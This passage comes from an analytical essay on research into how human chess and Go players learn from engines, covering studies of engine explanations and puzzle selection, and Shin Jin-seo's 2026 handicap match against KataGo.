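The revised version attributes the pattern to motivation, because keen players both study their losses and improve for other reasons. To separate the effect of feedback from that of motivation, the researchers looked for things that affect whether a player uses the feature but not how well they play. They chose whether the player had ever tried it before and how many games other people analysed that day. After this correction, the effect of feedback was zero.

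The correction is open to doubt, since keen players are more likely to try the feature for the first time. Players also had only about 1.2 games analysed on average, so the study can't show what a player would gain from going over every loss. It does show that comparing people who choose to use an engine with people who don't can be misleading.

Each analysed game was associated with an improvement of 0.037 points among the stronger half of players and 0.021 among the weaker half. The researchers conclude that access to engines widens the gap in skill. These figures are not corrected for motivation, so they don't show how much of the improvement the engine caused.

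Riedl and Bogert have better evidence about the variety of openings than the correlation they found between feedback and narrower play. They compared the 15 days before and after each of 42 updates to Lichess. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the 24 updates that concerned the analysis feature, rose by 0.19 after the other 18, and did not change clearly around 100 randomly chosen dates. The fall is only just statistically significant, although it was larger when they compared 30 days. They also counted an update as concerning the analysis feature if its release notes contained the word "analysis", which is a crude way to find changes that led more people to use the engine.

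### Explanations in words

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, found that the lines an engine recommends are often too long or complicated for most players to follow. A sentence giving the reason for a move might be easier to use.

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested written explanations of recommended moves in chess endings with at most 12 pieces. Their program took the features that Stockfish added up to evaluate a position, picked the ones that contributed most to the recommended move, and put each into a ready-made sentence. If the main feature was a pawn with a clear path, the player read that the move helps the pawn advance. People trained over several days and then played without the sentences.

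One version of the lessons gave reasons based only on Stockfish's features, and another added knowledge from human experts. The version with human knowledge improved play significantly more than both forms of training that gave no reasons. The added knowledge included checkmate, which had no term of its own in Stockfish's evaluation formula. Stockfish now evaluates positions with a neural network, so a program can no longer read off the features in this way.

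An explanation might also help players just by making them look at the move for longer, whatever it says. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment designed to separate this effect from that of the content. Learners studied forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins. Some saw only the best moves, some also saw explanations with no useful content, and some saw explanations they could act on. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests how people learn from explanations, not whether a program can produce good ones.

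Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, try to describe a whole plan in ordinary English. Stockfish supplies the best move, up to three strong replies, the best answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the puzzle. A puzzle with three moves for the player and two for the opponent gives up to nine lines, compared with more than 1,200 if the opponent could play any of 35 moves each time. A language model then writes the description.

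The researchers test a description by giving it to a player who has to solve the puzzle. After each of the player's moves, they try up to three replies by the opponent and continue with the one the player handles worst, so a description that covers only the expected reply will score badly. Language models playing 100 puzzles did better with the descriptions than without them, but usually not as well as with the engine's raw lines. Telling the models the relevant concepts, such as "fork", made little difference.

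Cui and colleagues warn against relying on language models as substitutes for human players. They also tested people and found that the descriptions helped. But the test measures how well someone carries out a plan in the puzzle the plan was written for, and a player could do that without learning anything useful for the next puzzle.

### Choosing puzzles from past attempts

A program can also teach by choosing what a player practises, without explaining anything. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses 1.5 billion puzzle attempts by 3.1 million people on Chess.com. The site picks puzzles at random from those rated within 200 points of the player, and offers easier ones after failures. Offline reinforcement learning uses records of these past choices to search for a better rule for picking puzzles, without testing new rules on people.

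The program first turns each player's rating and recent results into a list of numbers, and does the same for each puzzle. It then estimates how much reward usually follows from a given situation. Finally, it learns to imitate the site's past choices, giving more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. The reward for one puzzle is

(c / N) × e^(0.002 × (puzzle's rating − player's rating))

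where c is the number of moves the player got right out of N. A player rated 800 who solves a puzzle rated 1,000 earns 1.49, and one who gets half the moves right earns 0.75. Solving a puzzle rated 600 earns 0.67.

No one trained with the new program. The researchers estimated its results from the old records by giving more weight to attempts at puzzles the new program would have been more likely to choose. They did this over 32 puzzles at a time.

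| Player's puzzle rating | Reward with Chess.com's choices | Estimated reward with the new choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100–600 | 16.9 | 57.4 |
| 600–1,000 | 19.5 | 39.2 |
| 1,000–1,500 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| Above 1,500 | 13.5 | 13.6 |

The first estimate, 57.4, looks too high. Chess.com's rule allows puzzles rated up to 200 points above the player, and a player who solved 32 puzzles at that limit perfectly would earn about 47.7. If the figures are totals over 32 puzzles, the recorded attempts could not have yielded 57.4, and the reweighting probably inflated it.

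The reward also measures players' success on hard puzzles, not their improvement. The program could increase the reward by finding puzzles that are easier than their ratings suggest, which would teach players very little. Eight strong players rated a sample of puzzles, and language models then imitated their judgements on a larger set. The models rated the new program's puzzles as somewhat more fun and harder, but not significantly better in quality. Only a trial with learners could show whether people improve faster with these puzzles.

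### Motifs and tactics as short programs

To collect their motifs, Press and Golubev start with 200,000 positions from online games, half favourable to the player to move and half unfavourable. For each motif that the language model proposes, a computer counts how often it is true in each half. "The player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5 per cent of the favourable positions and 5.5 per cent of the unfavourable ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. The method keeps motifs with a difference above one point unless they largely duplicate a better one, and gives the model feedback on the rejected ones. It repeats this 100 times.

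To explain a move, the method compares positions that follow it with those that follow a weaker move. Each motif's fit is the lower of two figures: how often the motif is true after the good move, and how often it is false after the weaker one. The method multiplies this fit by the motif's general difference, and the language model turns the highest-scoring motifs into sentences. For a knight move to the centre in a 1980 game by Anatoly Karpov, an earlier method gave the knight's central position as the reason, while the new one gave the material balance, king safety and the pressure of the attack.

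This ranking favours broad advantages that players already know, so a rare idea that fully explains a strange move could easily rank below a common one that explains it badly. For example, the material motif would score 0.28 with a fit of only 50 per cent, while a motif with a difference of five points would score 0.05 even with a perfect fit.

In Go, where KataGo judged the positions, one motif compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. Liberties are the empty points next to a group that keep it from being captured. The titled players who compared explanations saw only chess positions and did not have to use what they read. When two of them judged the same pair, they agreed 63 per cent of the time, so how much a player likes an explanation is a rather unreliable guide to its quality.

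*Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) expresses chess tactics as logical rules. An older system derives a rule from examples that a person has labelled. The researchers turn the rule into a tactic, which checks whether its conditions hold in a position and, if so, suggests a move. The fork tactic looks for a move that attacks the enemy king and another piece at once. It applied in 32 per cent of 325,830 positions.

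The rule is easy to read, but its suggested moves scored poorly when evaluated with Stockfish. On a measure of how far suggestions fall short of the engine's best move, where lower is better, the fork tactic scored 676 and a random legal move scored 328. The definition does not require the forking piece to be safe, so some of the suggested moves may lose it. However, the measure adds up the shortfalls of up to three suggestions from the tactic, but only one from the random baseline. When evaluated with a program that imitates beginners, the fork tactic did better than random. The researchers tested the tactics only against engines and did not teach them to anyone.

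### Easy to follow, or true to the engine?

An explanation can match an engine's choices closely and still be useless to a person. Cui and colleagues' raw lines contain more of the engine's plan than the English description does, but a player would have to remember them all. The word "fork" is easy to remember but leaves out nearly everything needed to play the position. Cui and colleagues use "faithfulness" for how closely an explanation matches the engine's choices and "compactness" for how easy it is to remember. They test faithfulness by checking whether a player can recover good moves from the description, and aim for compactness by limiting how many lines go into it.

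A description can pass this test without matching how the engine reached its decision. Das and Chernova came closest to describing that process, because their sentences named terms from Stockfish's own formula. But the formula scores a single position, and much of the reason for a move lies in the search through later ones. Press and Golubev's test compares positions, and Krishnan and Martens's compares moves, so neither examines the engine's internal workings. Krishnan and Martens also assume that a rule is easy to understand because it is written in logic and uses chess terms, but they did not measure whether readers understood it.

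A reason that predicts good moves in new positions is probably more useful to a learner than one that describes the engine's arithmetic, and it doesn't necessarily have to be complicated. Press and Golubev got almost the same scores from two language models, 0.296 with Fable 5 and 0.291 with Opus 5, although Fable 5 combined several chess ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs and Opus 5 used a single idea in 20 of its 30.

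### Lessons for amateurs and discoveries for experts

Some amateurs have yet to learn forks, pins and basic endings, which every grandmaster knows. Experiments with amateurs can show how best to present such knowledge, because teachers already understand it and can explain it well. When a move puzzles experts, someone has to find the explanation before anyone can teach it. Club players' improvement is therefore no evidence that a world champion can be taught an engine's unfamiliar ideas.

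Some results may still apply to experts. Poulidis's stronger students also relied on the button, and professionals may likewise learn less if they ask an engine before thinking for themselves. In the grandmaster trial, players attempted each puzzle before seeing AlphaZero's answer, as the more successful group of club players did.

Rules of thumb that help amateurs are less likely to help grandmasters. An amateur who has never considered king safety can improve by being told to check it, but a grandmaster has already checked it and needs to know why this position is an exception.

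Amateurs could still help test the method used with the grandmasters. Researchers could choose an idea that masters know and club players don't, and show the club players only example positions with the engine's moves. Masters could then judge whether the players had grasped the idea or had only become suspicious of natural moves. This would show whether people can learn an unfamiliar idea from examples alone, but not whether AlphaZero has ideas that masters lack, because the masters can judge the answers only if they already know the idea.

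## What professionals say they understand, and what they only imitate

Game records show which moves professionals adopted, but not how they studied them or which ones still baffle them. For that we have to rely on what the players say. Their accounts of how they study and what confuses them are good evidence, since a top player has little reason to pretend not to understand an engine's move. Their claims to understand a move are weaker evidence, because interviewers seldom change the position and ask whether the explanation still applies.

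### How professionals train

AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves* summarises a February 2026 MIT Technology Review report from Seoul on how Go professionals train. Engines have become a practical necessity, and professionals try to copy the engine's moves as closely as they can instead of developing their own style. Players once spent the day before a game resting or looking through old records, but now practise with engines until just before they play, according to 장 (2026) in the Korean newspaper report *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*.

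Matovic's forum thread *Article* (2026) quotes several of the people MIT Technology Review interviewed. Kim, a leading professional, says the engine seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". When she studies with it, she tries to develop a gut feeling more than to reason through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind engine moves. Similarly, one of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles found an idea hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

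Lee Sedol objects to imitating AI. He says he learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

Lee sounded more hopeful in September 2026. 장 reports him saying that a player who understands about three of every ten engine moves can reach the top ranks. He added that after years of study, professionals understand engines much better and have begun to play human Go again. Three in ten is a figure of speech, but it implies that even the best players don't understand most engine moves. Lee was speaking at an AI conference, where people expect optimism, but he doesn't only speak well of the technology. He told 연 (2026), in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다*, that he too lost his job to AI.

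Lee also says that engines have widened the gap between professionals because the top players use them better, according to 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026). MIT Technology Review reported that engines have narrowed the gap by helping everyone perfect their openings. Both could be right. Choi and colleagues found that weaker professionals gained more percentage points than stronger ones in the first 30 moves. If everyone now finishes the opening in a reasonable position, later moves decide more games, and the stronger player's advantage in that part of the game matters more.

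Engines also let players get expert-level criticism of their games at any time. MIT Technology Review reported that this has particularly helped women, who had long been at a disadvantage in Go. One contributor to Matovic's thread explains that students traditionally lived in a master's house, which made top-level teaching harder for women to get. Analysing the games of leading men with an engine also showed women how often those men make mistakes. A player can lose her awe of an opponent just by seeing how often his win rate drops, even if she doesn't understand the engine's moves.

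### What 37.5 per cent agreement means

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, is often described as the most engine-like professional. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* reports that he plays KataGo's recommended move 37.5 per cent of the time, the highest rate of any professional and 31.6 per cent above the average. If the 31.6 per cent is relative, the average professional does so about 28.5 per cent of the time.

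These numbers look low next to the 2023 study of professional games, in which about 40 per cent of all human moves matched KataGo's choice. The study's rate is probably higher because it used only the first 60 moves, where agreement is easier. The world's best player is very unlikely to play less like an engine than the average professional since 1950. The rate also depends on the engine's version and search time.

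Even a carefully measured match rate would not show how much Shin copies KataGo, since he may have found some of the matching moves himself and learned some of the others from KataGo.

### The terms of Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention that he had a handicap, and the result is easy to misread without knowing the terms. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), gives the time limits. The Go teacher Nate Morse explains the compensation in Lantz's interview.

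| | Shin Jin-seo (Black) | KataGo (White) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Two stones on the board | First move after those stones |
| Compensation | None | Half a point |
| Time | Five hours, then 30 seconds a move | 20 seconds a move |
| Thinking during the opponent's turn | Allowed | Switched off |

The half point, used instead of the usual 7½, only prevented a draw. Estimates of Shin's lead at the start range from about 17 to 18½ points.

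*'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) describes KataGo as the highest-specification Go engine in existence. That doesn't establish how strong it was in the match, because how many playouts it can run in 20 seconds depends on the computer.

Whether KataGo's handicap mode was on matters as much as the hardware. Its developers trained this mode by having copies with many playouts play against copies with few. In this mode, KataGo tends to play complicated moves that a weaker opponent will probably answer badly, even if an equal opponent could refute them. Morse believes the mode was off, which would have made the match easier for Shin.

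### How the three games went

KataGo's first move in the opening game approached a corner from an unusual distance. According to Morse, Shin took it as a sign that the engine was trying to exploit him rather than play the best moves. He played too cautiously, then overcorrected by starting a fight in the centre. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that he resigned after 245 moves.

Morse had also guessed from that move that the handicap mode was on, because KataGo almost never plays it otherwise. If the mode was off, both men misread the move, one of them during the match. Even the best player in the world had to guess why the engine had made its first move, and acting on his guess probably hurt him.

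In the second game Shin chose the flying knife, a long and complicated sequence that fills a large part of the board. He had an 18-point lead and wanted to leave KataGo as little open space as possible to catch up. Complications in a corner normally help the player who is behind, but Morse says Shin had already memorised the answers from KataGo. KataGo attacked fiercely in the middle game, and Shin told reporters that for a while he thought he would lose. He won by 4½ points after 290 moves and about four hours and 50 minutes, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026).

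Shin combined imitation and understanding closely in that game. He played the corner moves from memory, but he could see without an engine's verdict why that corner suited his situation. By the same reasoning, a player who is behind should avoid the sequence because he needs open space.

정 (2026) writes in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* that Shin had prepared his strategy for more than a month. In the third game he again gave up small amounts to keep the position simple, and won by 11½ points in 221 moves. He told the newspaper Busan Ilbo that he had become confident before move 100 because he expected no big changes in the territories. He was probably talking about this game, given how the other two went.

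Live in the Future argues that Shin won by completely abandoning his engine-like play. That can't be true of the second game if Morse is right about the corner. It is closer to the truth for the third, where Shin deliberately chose moves that KataGo would have scored lower, because he preferred a simpler position to an extra point or two.

### How much of the gap remains

Shin told Busan Ilbo that games against the engine without a handicap are still too hard for people, and that he chose the two-stone handicap himself. He said the most valuable result was his conviction that the gap can shrink.

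Three games are too few to measure that gap precisely. Professionals win about 10 per cent of their fast two-stone games against the engine FineArt. A player with a 10 per cent chance in each game would win at least two out of three about 3 per cent of the time, so Shin's chance per game was probably higher under these terms. But a player with a 30 per cent chance would win at least two about 22 per cent of the time, and one with a 90 per cent chance would lose at least one game 27 per cent of the time.

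The time limits probably explain some of the difference from those fast games. In the second game KataGo made about 145 moves at up to 20 seconds each, so it used at most 48 minutes. That leaves about four hours for Shin.

The score of the third game suggests a smaller gap than the handicap does. Shin began about 18½ points ahead and finished 11½ ahead, so he lost only 7 points over about 110 moves. Morse doesn't believe, with good reason, that Shin could have held his own in an even game without compensation, even though 7 points is roughly what White gets for moving second. A player who is far ahead can give up points to keep the game simple, but a player in an even game needs every point and must accept fights he would rather avoid. The 7 points are also a net figure, so any points KataGo lost on risky moves that failed offset Shin's own losses.

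KataGo's opponents also give it a psychological advantage. When a human player starts a fight or ignores a weak group, the opponent may suspect a bluff. 羊城晚报 observes that when an engine does the same, the opponent is almost certain it has an answer, so strong players avoid fights they might be able to win. Trust in the engine, though useful in training, can therefore hurt players who face it.

Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the match as an attempt to show that people can learn to play better with AI's help. The match alone can't show this, because no player from before 2016 faced KataGo on the same terms. Lee says that engines have made the difference between him and Shin like heaven and earth, and that he would now need a handicap against Shin. But Lee retired in 2019, and Shin might have become stronger than him even without engines.

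The next match may be a harder test. Morse has heard that the sponsors want one every year, and that next time KataGo may search during its opponent's turn and use its handicap mode. KataGo's first official release with transformer networks came out eight days after the last match, so it will probably be stronger next year even with the same settings.

### Trained intuition or an answer key?

Professionals disagree about whether they are developing judgement by studying engine moves or just memorising verdicts.

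The case for judgement starts from how people have traditionally learned Go. Students played through masters' games, and teachers told them which moves were good or bad, often without being able to give a complete reason. After thousands of examples, students could judge new positions without knowing how they did it. Kim's description of developing a gut feeling fits this tradition, except that he learned from an engine instead of a master.

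Morse's comparison of Shin and KataGo makes that kind of training look sensible. He thinks Shin calculates at least as well as KataGo did in the match, but cannot judge the results as accurately. Shin may see that two lines both leave him ahead without knowing which leaves him ahead by 7 points and which by 9. This is one teacher's opinion, and KataGo's calculation surely matters too, because search adds so much to an engine's strength. But if judgement is the main weakness, a player needs many accurately graded examples, and an engine can supply more of them than any human master.

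The opposing view is that a student could ask a master why, whereas an engine gives its answer before the student has formed a question. The student then knows the move but can't connect it to other positions. Lee and Nam both raise this worry in their remarks about an answer key and missing principles. The experiment with chess club members also supports it, since those who could reveal the best move before thinking improved about half as much as those who couldn't.

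Some of the reasons that players are said to have lost were bad. Before AlphaGo, professionals could explain fluently why the early 3-3 invasion was a mistake, but their explanation assumed exchanges that the invader did not have to make. Other moves may never have had a short explanation.

How a player uses the engine probably matters more than the engine itself. Morse says he forms a theory, predicts that KataGo will rate his move half a point above another, and then checks. Sometimes the move loses 3 points instead, and he has to work out why. He contrasts this with players who look at the engine's answers first, and with weaker players who have become far too confident that a move is right because KataGo picks it too. A reader of Karlsson's essay makes a similar distinction, citing the professional Michael Redmond, who explores variations in depth in his online analysis and relates them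 to similar positions he knows from experience.

Accounts conflict on how top professionals use what they have learned from engines. MIT Technology Review, reporting from Seoul, found that they copied engines as closely as they could. Morse says they now apply few of the engine's lessons in games against each other, and that opening study has become less about exact sequences than about principles, such as recognising when to leave a pattern unfinished. He admits he doesn't know well how top professionals work with engines, so the reporting from Seoul deserves more weight on their daily routine. Neither account shows how well the players would do without a familiar pattern.

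### Can a professional predict when KataGo will stop invading?

The early 3-3 invasion would make a good test, because nearly every professional plays it and its value depends on the rest of the board. The flying knife would be less suitable. Morse counts it among the few corner sequences in which a player should usually answer each move, so "continue the sequence" would nearly always be the right prediction.

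Researchers could prepare 20 unfamiliar opening positions in which the invasion is possible. KataGo would rate the invasion within half a point of the best move in ten positions, and at least 2 points worse in the other ten, after a change to one or two distant stones. Professionals would say for each position whether KataGo recommends the invasion. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right about 2 per cent of the time.

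A professional who had only memorised that the invasion is good would recommend it everywhere and score about ten. A professional with trained intuition would do clearly better, perhaps without being able to say why. To test whether professionals could explain their choices, the researchers would also ask which stone made the difference and check the answer by moving that stone.

Nobody seems to have given professionals such a test. Morse's predictions come close, but he is a teacher rather than a professional, and he mentions them as a way of learning, without reporting how often they were right.

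Shin has made bolder predictions. According to Morse, he sometimes says in commentaries on his world championship games that a move KataGo recommends is an error and that another move is correct. A player who had only memorised KataGo's evaluations would have no grounds for saying this. Anyone can check such a claim by letting KataGo search both moves for much longer and seeing whether it then rates Shin's move higher. Researchers could score the predictions in his commentaries this way, including the ones he got wrong.
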